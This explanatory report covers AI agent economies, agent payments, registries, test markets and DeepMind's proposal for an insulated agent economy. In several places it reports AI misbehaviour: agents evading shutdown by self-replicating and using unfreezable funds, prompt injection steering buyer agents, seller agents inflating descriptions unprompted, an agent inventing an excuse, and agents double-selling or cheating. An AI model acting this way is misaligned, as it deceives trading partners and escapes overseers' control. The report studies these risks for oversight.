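Xu proposes restricting what agents can buy, for example by allowing computing but not human labour, and requiring several parties to approve large payments. Designated safety bodies could halt a dangerous agent's transactions. But more effective controls would make the agent less independent.

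Liability raises the same conflict. Xu would first hold an agent's creator or operator responsible for any harm, then gradually shift the burden to insurance and to money the agents had deposited. Xu acknowledges that sponsors who bear full liability will keep tight control of their agents. This limits the agents' independence but helps oversight, because it gives an identifiable person a reason to watch them.

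### Truth Terminal

Some people call Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire, but a person controlled its wallet. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, built the chatbot on Meta's Llama 70B model and let it post on X. Its fortune came from other people:

1. In July 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to an address the bot had posted, according to Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024). Helm, a journalist who profiled Ayrey, described this as an apparent attempt to help fund his project.
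2. That October, an anonymous user created a novelty token called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some to its wallet. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* reports that another X user then encouraged the bot to discuss the token. It did so repeatedly, and the price rose as people bought.
3. Other people sent the wallet their own tokens in the hope that the bot would promote them. The wallet's value eventually reached about $40 million on paper.

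The bot did not create GOAT and could not trade it. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* says the bot could produce only text and memes, and quotes Ayrey's statement that the wallet "is managed by me". Ayrey promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, and to leave its tokens alone until he had a transparent way to decide what to do with them. A year later he was establishing a non-profit foundation for the bot, according to TBS Graduates' *Meet Truth Terminal*, which summarises a BBC report.

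Ayrey had some control over the posts too. According to the Daily Dot, he had the log-ins for the bot's X account but said he did not post to it himself and had deleted only two posts. He also monitored the bot in real time. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described choosing among branches of the model's output and steering it towards novelty.

Some observers nevertheless saw an AI persuading people to give it resources. amistrongeryet, a sceptical newsletter on AI, quotes one who thought this matched the worst fears of people who worry about AI. This is partly true, because the bot's posts attracted money even though it had no key to the wallet and could not make payments. Ayrey also said the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf. But Andreessen chose to donate, traders chose to buy, and Ayrey decided what happened to the wallet, so anyone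 who wanted to question or stop its spending knew to go to him.

### Automaton

In early 2026, the developer Sigil Wen claimed to have built the first AI that could cover its own costs, improve itself and copy itself without human involvement, as EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reports. His project, Conway Research, released the software as Automaton, with code that anyone could read and run.

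According to Automaton's README file, once a person installs the program, a set-up wizard creates a wallet and obtains access to Conway's services. The wizard then asks for a name, the creator's blockchain address and a "genesis prompt" containing the agent's starting instructions. After that, the agent repeatedly decides what to do, does it and looks at the result. It stops running if it cannot pay its costs.

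TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), which summarises an interview with Wen, says an automaton can rent computing, launch apps, buy web domains and pay for its use of AI models without a person approving each step. It is meant to earn enough to cover these costs. It can also edit its own code and switch to a newer model.

It is much less clear that any automaton has done so. Wen was vague in the interview about what brought in money, so it is unclear who the customers were or how much they paid. The best-documented support came from Wen himself. He said he was loading $1,000 of credits at a time and had used up the limits on his personal credit cards. In the README, he wrote that he had bought more servers for Conway Cloud, the hosting service on which automatons run.

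People also supplied the instructions and installed the software. An automaton checks GitHub, a site where developers share code, for updates, so the project's developers can influence it after launch. The agent's own code is open, but according to the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, a closed-source Conway server keeps the accounts and verifies transactions. It is therefore easier for an outsider to check how an automaton works than to check whether it makes a profit.

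An older project, Spore.fun, came closer to separating agents from their creators' money. Since 2024, its agents have run in sealed hardware with their own wallets and social-media accounts, and have launched tokens to pay for their computing and to create successor agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* cites a study that found that some agents survived market pressure, others died out, and some exploited quirks of the platform. But Qu and colleagues note that most projects of this type depend on a single source of income, usually novelty tokens, and that a change in a platform's rules could cut it off.

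### A public register of agents

An agent with no company behind it needs some other way to convince strangers to deal with it. ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard intended to provide one. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*. It has been in use since January 2026 and now runs on more than 20 blockchain networks, although it is still a draft. The standard defines three registries:

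- **Identity:** gives each agent a numbered token that points to a file with its name, its description and the addresses of its services.
- **Reputation:** stores ratings from clients. An agent's owner and authorised operators cannot rate it.
- **Validation:** records independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the task, for example, or verify a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the result.

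The Validation Registry was not part of the official deployment in September 2026, because its developers had withdrawn it for more work.

Registration proves that the entry's creator controlled a blockchain address. If the owner names a separate wallet for payments, a signature must also show control of that wallet. The specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, says it "cannot cryptographically guarantee" that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that an entry also does not identify the AI model, so an agent's behaviour could change completely while its identity stayed the same. The entry does not establish which person or company is responsible either.

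An ERC-8004 identity is also less independent than the kind Xu describes, because it is property that its owner can sell, along with its ratings. A buyer could use an agent's good record to attract customers to an unrelated service.

### How many registered agents exist

By 13 May 2026, there were 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. Far fewer had a valid file that listed at least one service:

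| Blockchain | Registrations | Valid file and declared service |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% |
| BSC | 90,145 | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% |

That is about 12,000 agents, or 7% of registrations. This number may still be too high, because a service can be listed even if it doesn't work or doesn't use AI.

The launch on Ethereum shows how the total grew so quickly. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 entries, which all appeared within 7.7 hours on 29 January. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest owners held more than half of the entries. Liu could retrieve a readable description for only 72 of the agents.

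Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. On Base, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them to different addresses. The platform may have been signing up its users. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites another study that found many registrations but little activity. Registration alone is therefore weak evidence that a payer is an AI agent, though Hodge counted it in his strict test only when the payer also showed a months-long pattern of payments.

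### Buying a reputation for a fraction of a cent

The ratings are even less reliable than the identities. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that 98.7% to 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. During the study, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent any USDC transfers of the kind x402 uses.

The deployed registry accepts almost any number as a rating, so one reviewer can set an agent's average to any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of (n + 1)τ − nm changes the average to τ. For an agent with ten ratings averaging 80, one rating of 190 would raise the average to 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

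Capping ratings at 100 would help only a little. An agent with n ratings averaging m would need n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise its average to τ. The agent with ten ratings would need ten more, costing less than three cents in total on Base, where a rating typically costs $0.0027. The median agent would need only one.

The registry does not calculate an official score, and the specification warns against averaging every rating. A buyer could count only ratings from reviewers it knows, or only those with a payment receipt. But only 0.6% of the ratings on Base had a receipt, so the second method would exclude almost all of them.

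To look for coordinated reviews, the study traced who had first funded each reviewer's wallet. It flagged 59.2% of reviewers on BSC, 73.5% on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base because they shared a funder with other reviewers. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with none. A shared funder does not prove a shared owner, so these figures may be too high. But the larger groups rated long lists of agents, giving similar scores and identical labels, which looks more like automation than the opinions of separate customers.

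The study suggests requiring proof of a payment or task with every rating, using the median instead of the average, and limiting the influence of reviewers with the same funder. Proof of payment would not be enough, because an operator could pay its own agent and then review it, much as linked wallets already pay one another through x402.

### Can an agent earn its keep?

Qu and colleagues define a self-funding agent as one whose expected revenue at least covers its operating costs over a given period. They write the condition as:

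E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here, E[R] is expected revenue, and the costs are for running the AI model, using other tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work. An agent can therefore do its job well and still lose money.

There is little formal evidence on how much agents can earn, and it quickly becomes outdated. The Remote Labor Index, published in 2025, tested agents on real freelance projects, including game development, 3D animation and architectural design. They produced work of professional quality on only about 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved much since then, especially on long software tasks, so this figure is a poor guide to what they could earn now, and it leaves out costs. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a comprehensive benchmark of both revenue and expenses.

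A few people have published accounts of their own agents. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), a blog post written in the voice of an agent, reports that all the agent's income came from a single contract and equaled about 2% of its costs. *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks, 2 sales, $54* (Olivia, 2026) describes two sales of a $27 package of instructions for coding tools. Qu and colleagues mention a more successful agent, which reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

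MiniMax says one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. At that price, the blogging agent would have made a small profit if it had few other costs. An agent selling web pages at Olostep's price of one cent would need to sell 16,800 a week to pay for the model. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* could attribute x402 income to some registered agents on Base, and the median agent among them had received 70 cents in total, enough to run the model for 42 minutes. These agents may have had other income, and more of them could break even in future because the cost of AI is falling.

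Buying computing power looks easier for an agent than earning the money for it. Some services already sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency, and a growing number of cloud providers accept it. Singh says an agent can open an account with Alchemy, a blockchain-services company, using only a wallet. But the existence of these services does not show how reliably a model could find them, rent suitable servers and keep itself running without help.

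### Switching off an agent that pays its own way

People can normally get rid of an unwanted program by no longer paying for its server. If an agent earned enough to rent its own, it could keep running after its principal lost interest, went bankrupt or died. Qu and colleagues set out how an agent might reach this position in four levels:

1. **Tool-assisted:** a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and money, and can end the agent by withdrawing them.
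2. **Self-funding:** the agent covers its own costs but depends on a particular host.
3. **Replicating:** it can rent new servers and copy itself onto them, together with its keys and memory.
4. **Fully self-sovereign:** it can also revise its methods and code as conditions change.

A self-funding agent still stops if its host shuts it down, however much money it has. An agent that copies itself can survive as long as it launches working copies faster than people remove them. If hosts removed five copies a day, it would have to launch more than five a day and earn enough to pay for them.

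Qu and colleagues also worry that such an agent, if instructed to maximise revenue, might discover that spam or phishing paid better than lawful work, even if its developer never intended this. It could also hire people to do what software cannot. Training a model to respect the law would reduce this risk, but the effect might not last through years of financial pressure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected more broadly to Wen's announcement, warning that giving AI more autonomy without strong alignment with human interests could increase systemic risk.

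One reply is that an agent with its own wallet still depends on companies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* stresses that operators can still shut down the models and servers the agent runs on. Circle can freeze USDC at a given address, subject to the law, even if nobody knows the wallet's key. This reply is convincing for today's agents, because Automatons depend on Conway's servers and nearly all the money in x402 is USDC.

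Qu and colleagues respond that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. An agent could spread copies across several hosts and countries. It could run an openly available model on a rented server so that no model provider could cut it off, or hold bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it. But it would need hosts with suitable processors, and bitcoin would be of little use with x402 sellers, few of whom take anything except USDC.

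The companies must also know which agent to stop. A host that accepts anonymous payments may not realise that several of its customers are copies of one program. Qu and colleagues suggest that hosts watch for unusual patterns in automated server rentals. If an agent runs in sealed hardware, its host can turn off the machine but can't see what the agent is doing, so it would have to use outside evidence, such as complaints or payment records, to decide whether to shut it down.

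## Two test markets with AI agents on both sides

The public ledger for x402 shows that one wallet paid another, but not the messages that led to the payment. Microsoft and Anthropic have each run a test market in which they could see both the payments and the messages. Microsoft simulated the customers and businesses in its market, while Anthropic had agents trade its employees' real belongings. Tomašev and colleagues recommend pilots of this kind before agents trade more freely.

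### Ordering flautas in a simulated market

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, released in October 2025, is an open-source program for simulating markets in which agents represent both sides. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customers wanted either Mexican food or home improvements. The people, menus, prices and money were all synthetic.

One customer, for example, wanted a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. An order went as follows:

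1. The customer's agent wrote a search query and received a list of business names and descriptions, ten to a page.
2. It sent messages to some of the businesses to ask about prices, seating or anything else the descriptions left out.
3. A business's agent answered and sent a proposal that listed the items, the quantities and the price.
4. The customer's agent accepted a proposal by paying for it.

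Microsoft's researchers scored each purchase by how much better off it left the customer:

utility = V × F − P

V is the value to the customer of a purchase that meets the whole request. The researchers set it at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it missed any. P is the price paid. If flautas cost $10 on average, V is $20. A restaurant that charges $11 and has outdoor seating and live music leaves the customer $9 better off. One that charges $8 but has no music leaves the customer $8 worse off than buying nothing, because it misses a requirement.

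Consumer welfare is the total for all customers. It is highest if everyone buys from the cheapest business that meets their whole request.

### Longer lists, worse purchases

The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three smaller models that anyone can download. When the agents had to search for businesses themselves, the commercial models did better than programs that chose among businesses with the right items either at random or by lowest price. When the software gave each agent the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 and several others came close to the maximum. Finding suitable businesses was therefore harder for these agents than choosing among them.

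Agents made worse purchases with more search results. When the list grew from 3 results to 100, welfare fell by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 4% for GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred, but its welfare score still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350.

The researchers suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses both add to the text an agent has to keep track of and make the first proposals it receives more likely to be bad. An agent that accepts an early proposal then ends up with a poor purchase.

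### The first offer usually won

The agents did tend to take early proposals. Microsoft measured how often each model accepted the first, second or third offer to arrive:

| Model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4b | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

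The *Magentic Marketplace* paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but that range is rough. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first offer only 4.5 times as often as the third. The percentages in the table are also all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model.

It is also unclear how much customers lost by taking the first offer. In a companion test of list order, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers here were also identical, customers lost nothing. The test would then show that agents do not wait to compare offers, but not how much better a later offer would have to be for them to choose it.

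If agents shop this way, a restaurant gains more from answering a second faster than from cutting its prices. This would be hard to spot in a real market's records. The customer's log would show a suitable offer at an acceptable price, and a better offer might never have arrived because the agent had already paid.

The commercial models chose about equally often from each position in the search results. Unlike search results, offers arrive one at a time, so the agent has to decide whether to wait for another.

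These models are now more than a year old, and Microsoft does not appear to have rerun the market with newer ones. Two later studies by other researchers examined the order in which options appear, not the order in which sellers reply. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 models choose between New York hotels. Five small, weak models took the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered, while the other 23 responded to price and quality. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), by contrast, found a strong bias towards the first option among AI shoppers.

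*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) offers a closer parallel, although its agents searched for answers instead of goods. Each agent got a page of search results that included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and the researchers swapped the order of the two. The swap changed how often nine of the ten models adopted an answer, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected an order effect in only one model. The two conditions differed in more than timing, so the comparison between them is loose.

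The results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that the bias comes from ending the search too early. When the misleading document came first and the agent never opened the correct one, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. It never did so in the 58 trials in which it opened the correct document. If shopping agents behave similarly, a market could reduce the bias by blocking payment until an agent has received several offers or a short waiting period has passed.

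An early offer can also influence the price. In simulated trading for *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first agent to act set its price more or less arbitrarily, and agents on the other side then made opening offers close to it, though they didn't have to. One smaller GPT model partly reversed the pattern.

### Fake awards and false alarms

Microsoft's researchers also had some businesses lie in their descriptions. A restaurant might claim a Michelin listing or 50,000 satisfied customers, or warn of food poisoning at its rivals. Two other versions used prompt injection, the technique that fooled the shoe-shopping agent in tests of AP2. One was an instruction to customers' agents to always choose this restaurant. The other was a fake emergency notice about a rival closed over E. coli and others under FBI investigation.

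Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all of them except the emergency notice. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4b sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used prompt injection, and the two smaller models were also swayed by the fake credentials and popularity claims.

The researchers wrote those false claims themselves, but newer seller agents can exaggerate without being prompted to. *Toolflation* (2026) describes 20 markets, run in late September 2026, in which agents sold software tools and could edit the descriptions that buyers' agents read. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash changed their descriptions on 77% to 100% of their turns, and the new versions claimed more than the tools delivered. A filter that looks for planted commands would probably miss these inflated descriptions because they contain none.

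### Colleagues trading snowboards and ping-pong balls

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that the company ran for a week in December 2025. Anthropic recruited 69 employees from its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions.

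The market ran in Slack, the messaging system Anthropic uses. Software picked agents at random, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language and never consulted the people they represented, who could not intervene once trading began. Anthropic does not recommend using agents this way in the real world.

The company ran four copies of the market at once. Only one was real, meaning people would hand over the goods afterwards, and participants did not know which until they had completed a survey. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

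One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A spending cap or a list of permitted items would not have prevented this, because he evidently liked that kind of snowboard and the price was within his budget. Another agent, arranging for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and invented a house move to explain it.

### What the better model was worth

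In two of the four markets, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Anthropic assigned the models separately for each market, so the same person, with the same belongings and instructions, might have Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Any consistent difference between Opus and Haiku agents' results was therefore probably due to the model.

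Participants made about two more deals when their agent was Opus than when it was Haiku. To measure the effect on prices, Anthropic took the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets and compared the sales of each item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, which are large differences in a market where the median price was $12. Together, these differences imply that an item would cost $5.13 more if Opus were selling to Haiku than if Haiku were selling to Opus.

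The estimates may be somewhat too high. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, and Opus may have been better at finding people who really wanted an item. Opus's items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Comparing each item with itself matters because simple averages are misleading. dgallitelli, a blogger who analysed the study's technical appendix, gives the average price for each pairing:

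| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

By these figures, a seller facing an Opus buyer would do slightly better with Haiku, but the four groups contain different goods, and one expensive snowboard can change a group's average a lot.

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic allowed for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less either. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect how well their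 agents performed.

A bad deal can have causes other than a weaker model. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in negotiations where only one side was fully informed. With all five AI models tested, the better-informed side came out behind, whether it was buying or selling, although standard economic models predict that it would come out ahead. At least 97.5% of the negotiations ended in a deal, so a principal who checked only whether the agent had reached one would have found nothing wrong.

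### A bicycle for $65 or $38

One participant was selling a broken folding bicycle. In a market where every agent ran on Opus, the seller's agent described it as about ten years old and in need of some care, and suggested $75. The buyer's agent, which spoke as a weary cowboy at its principal's request, pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55. It then accepted the seller's agent's counteroffer of $65. In another market, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

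A single pair of sales cannot prove that the model made the difference, because two negotiations over the same object can end at different prices by chance. The estimate from 161 items is much better evidence. But the bicycle sale shows how little an owner could learn from checking a deal. An owner who received $38 could have read every message and seen only some haggling over an old bicycle that ended at a plausible price. The $27 difference could be seen only because the same bicycle had also been sold in another market.

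Participants in Project Deal could read two of the four markets on Slack, one of which had mixed models, and the survey showed them the results of all four. They rated the fairness of individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides and each end meant unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

The average fairness rating is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic does not specify which party each end of the scale stood for. If one end meant unfair to the buyer and the other unfair to the seller, a Haiku user's losses as buyer and as seller would cancel out in the average. The satisfaction scores do not have this problem. Participants rated their deals about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale when they had Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant.

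Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them. Chance could easily produce that split. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so some participants may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect. Still, if the disadvantage had been obvious to most of them, the split would probably have been less even.

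This is the most important result from either market for oversight. Every deal left a record in plain English and was tied to a named colleague, which is far more information than x402's ledger provides, but the participants had no comparison that would reveal the disadvantage. Anthropic could make one because it had run the market four times and assigned the models at random. An ordinary marketplace runs once, and its operator would have only simple averages, which mix the effect of the model with differences between the goods. To detect the disadvantage, the operator would have to assign models at random for a while or compare many sales of nearly identical goods. It would also need to know which model each agent ran on.

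### Strangers, longer trading and chains of agents

Both markets lacked some of the pressures of real trade. Microsoft's customers had simple needs that were either met or not, and none of the agents learned from one purchase to the next. The food was simulated, so the welfare scores were only as realistic as the formula used to calculate them. Anthropic's traders were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet to exchange the goods, which gave them good reason to deal fairly. Their employer supplied the money, most items cost very little, and all the agents were versions of Claude. Anthropic analysed the results itself. According to dgallitelli, it did not register its analysis plan in advance and has not released the data.

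Neither study shows what happens when agents deal with hostile strangers who adapt their methods, or when they trade for months and build reputations. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) partly tested both in *BazaarBench*. They simulated second-hand markets in which 100 agents traded goods taken from real eBay listings and rated one another for 30 simulated days. They then put one of five models in charge of 20 of the agents for another week, with three different sets of instructions.

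Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. One GPT-5.5 agent promised its only tablet to two people. The agents made 71 such attempts across all the markets, rising to 107 when they had sales targets and deadlines, although they still had instructions to trade honestly. The market's design contributed to this, because it did not reserve an item once a seller accepted an offer.

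In the third condition, Wang and colleagues told the 20 agents to cheat. The share of their sales that the platform recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 13.9% to 55.5%, but for GPT-5.5 only from 13.1% to 16.2%. The overall share of deals that the platform counted as complete fell only from 86% to 83%, so an operator that tracked only completed deals would have had little reason to suspect anything.

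Reliable inspections would have removed nearly all the gain from cheating. The agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 when they were told to cheat. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings on the assumption that an inspection always reveals a missing or overstated item and that the buyer then refuses it. Buyers had inspected most of the goods before confirming the sale, so the recalculated earnings were almost equal, at $17.65 with honest instructions and $18.18 with dishonest ones. Real inspections would miss some faults. They also would not have helped the owner of the bicycle, which was exactly as described but sold for too little.

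Long chains of agents remain the least tested. In both Microsoft's and Anthropic's markets, each deal had one buyer and one seller, and no agent hired another to do its work. *Diagon* (2026) describes a market in which an agent posts a task from its principal, other agents submit sealed bids, and the winning contractor passes the work to a worker agent. The contractor also chooses the worker's model and reasoning effort. A principal could therefore pay for a capable agent of their own and still receive work done by a weak one that the contractor chose.

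## Google DeepMind's proposal for a sandboxed agent economy

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a September 2025 paper by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is about the rules for a large agent economy. Microsoft and Anthropic each wrote the rules for a much smaller market and watched agents trade in it. The paper gives its authors' personal views. They want people to design the agent economy deliberately because they expect it to develop by accident otherwise.

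### Four kinds of agent economy

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by origin as well as by permeability, or how far events inside and outside them affect each other. An economy is intentional if somebody builds it for a purpose, such as a safe experiment, and spontaneous if it results from people adopting agents for their own reasons. Either origin can go with either degree of permeability:

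| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Spontaneous** | Agents buying web pages with USDC | Agents in a closed world that start trading without instructions to do so |
| **Intentional** | Anthropic's market for its employees' belongings | A simulation in which agents bid for the right to work |

*Economy of Minds* (2026) describes a simulation of the kind in the bottom right-hand corner. Its agents compete in auctions for the right to act on a task, pay one another, and gain or lose wealth depending on the outcome. The system removes or revises agents that do badly.

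Examples of the spontaneous, impermeable case are the hardest to find. The nearest may be *AI Agent Economics* (2026), which ran 24 separate worlds of six agents each without telling the agents to imitate a market. When the agents had no means of production, they talked and governed public provision but made no substantive transfers to one another. The example fits only partly because the researchers closed the worlds deliberately, so only the trading could have been spontaneous. Tomašev and colleagues write that some insulation could arise by itself, for instance if people and agents had difficulty paying each other.

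### Why the default is spontaneous and permeable

Companies are already using agents, and shared standards make it easy for those agents to deal with one another. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects them to tools and data. A market can grow out of this without anyone planning it. The agents also have to deal with people and businesses that want to be paid in ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues think the result would be a spontaneous and permeable economy, which in practice means agents taking part in the human economy.

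No marketplace can insulate the agent economy alone. If nine marketplaces accepted only an insulated agent currency and a tenth took dollars, sellers who wanted dollars would go to the tenth, and a crash could spread through it. Each marketplace would have a reason to accept dollars, even if all ten would be safer if none did. Tomašev and colleagues call this a collective-action problem and think it is the main obstacle to an insulated economy.

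Events since then support the prediction about permeability. Nearly all the money in x402 is USDC, and AP2 works with bank cards. The prediction about origin is harder to judge. Coinbase and Google designed their protocols deliberately, but those protocols are ways to pay, not a whole market. The x402 Foundation is now able to coordinate, while the US government has issued no rules of its own, according to International Business Times' *AI Agents Are Buying Things Online* (2026). But many of the foundation's members make their money from payments, so they have little reason to make payments harder.

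### How a crash could spread

High-frequency trading programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. Because they react to one another, a fall in price can set off sales that push the price down further before anyone has worked out what is happening. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading. The programs involved were far simpler than AI agents. If something similar happened in a permeable agent economy, the losses could reach people who had never used an agent.

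Suppose companies let their agents buy computing time in advance and resell what they do not need. One large agent sells, the price drops, and other agents instructed to limit losses sell too. Within a minute the price has halved. If the agents had paid in dollars, their companies would have lost dollars, and a company that was counting on the resale might be unable to pay its staff.

The comparison fits today's agent payments poorly. A crash needs assets with changing prices and owners who depend on their value. Olostep charges one cent a page regardless of demand, and nobody holds web pages as an investment. PING, the speculative token that people created through x402, came closer to meeting these conditions than most x402 sales do. Tomašev and colleagues note that insulation depends partly on how much of all economic activity passes through the agents' markets, and x402's share is still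 tiny. The warning applies mainly to what agents might trade later.

### A currency for agents only

The paper's main proposal for slowing a crash is a separate currency for agents. In one of its examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same dates. One gives way in return for agent currency, which it can later spend on something its user cares about more. The assistants could make thousands of such trades without spending any dollars.

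Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because agents need to trade with people. They therefore want to allow regulated exchange between agent currency and ordinary money, with some human oversight. They expect insulation to vary by sector, with agents for high-risk work going through a sealed test environment first.

The paper leaves the rules of exchange open, and one possibility is a daily limit. If agents held a million credits worth a dollar each, and the exchange paid out at most $20,000 a day, they could cash out only 2% of the credits on the first day of a panic. Cashing out everything would take 50 days instead of a few minutes, which would give regulators time to find the cause.

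Such a limit would delay losses but not prevent them, since a company that had paid $10,000 for its credits would still hold credits worth less than that. It could also encourage a rush, because anyone who expected trouble would want to cash out early. Principals could evade the limit by settling privately in USDC. Exchange controls work only if they cover most of the routes out, so the collective-action problem returns.

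The paper also suggests several agent currencies, each for a particular community or goal, so that the failure of one would not bring down the others. The idea is modeled on community currencies, which local groups issue to encourage activities such as volunteering. One set of design principles the paper cites would forbid exchanging such a currency for others, while a looser reading would allow exchange up to a low limit. A currency tied to shared computing, another of the paper's ideas, would be harder to keep separate, because anyone who would otherwise rent a server would have a reason to buy the credits, even without an official exchange.

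Tomašev and colleagues recommend open standards so that agents can trade easily across platforms, but easier trade can weaken insulation by giving failures more ways to spread between platforms. They also warn that agents could displace workers, which a currency barrier would not prevent. If agents did a firm's accounts for credits, its accountants could still lose their jobs. The paper proposes training and a stronger social safety net for displaced workers.

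### Equal budgets and the envy test

A separate currency would also let its designers decide how much each person starts with. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people with equal budgets bidding for resources at an auction. In their version, each user would receive the same number of credits, and the user's agent would bid for shared resources such as computing power, private datasets and priority in a queue. The result is fair if it passes the envy test, which requires that no user prefer another user's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

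Take two users, Ana and Ben, with 100 credits each. Their agents bid exactly what each resource is worth to them, the higher bidder pays its own bid, and unspent credits keep their value for later auctions:

| Resource | Bid for Ana | Bid for Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 60 | 30 | Ana |
| Computing time | 25 | 40 | Ben |
| Priority slot | 15 | 30 | Ben |

Ana gets a dataset worth 60 to her and keeps 40 credits, for a total of 100. Ben gets resources worth 70 to him and keeps 30 credits, also for a total of 100. Ana values Ben's resources at 25 + 15 = 40, so with his 30 credits, his result would be worth 70 to her. Ben values Ana's dataset at 30, so with her 40 credits, her result would also be worth 70 to him. Neither wants to swap, so the auction passes the test.

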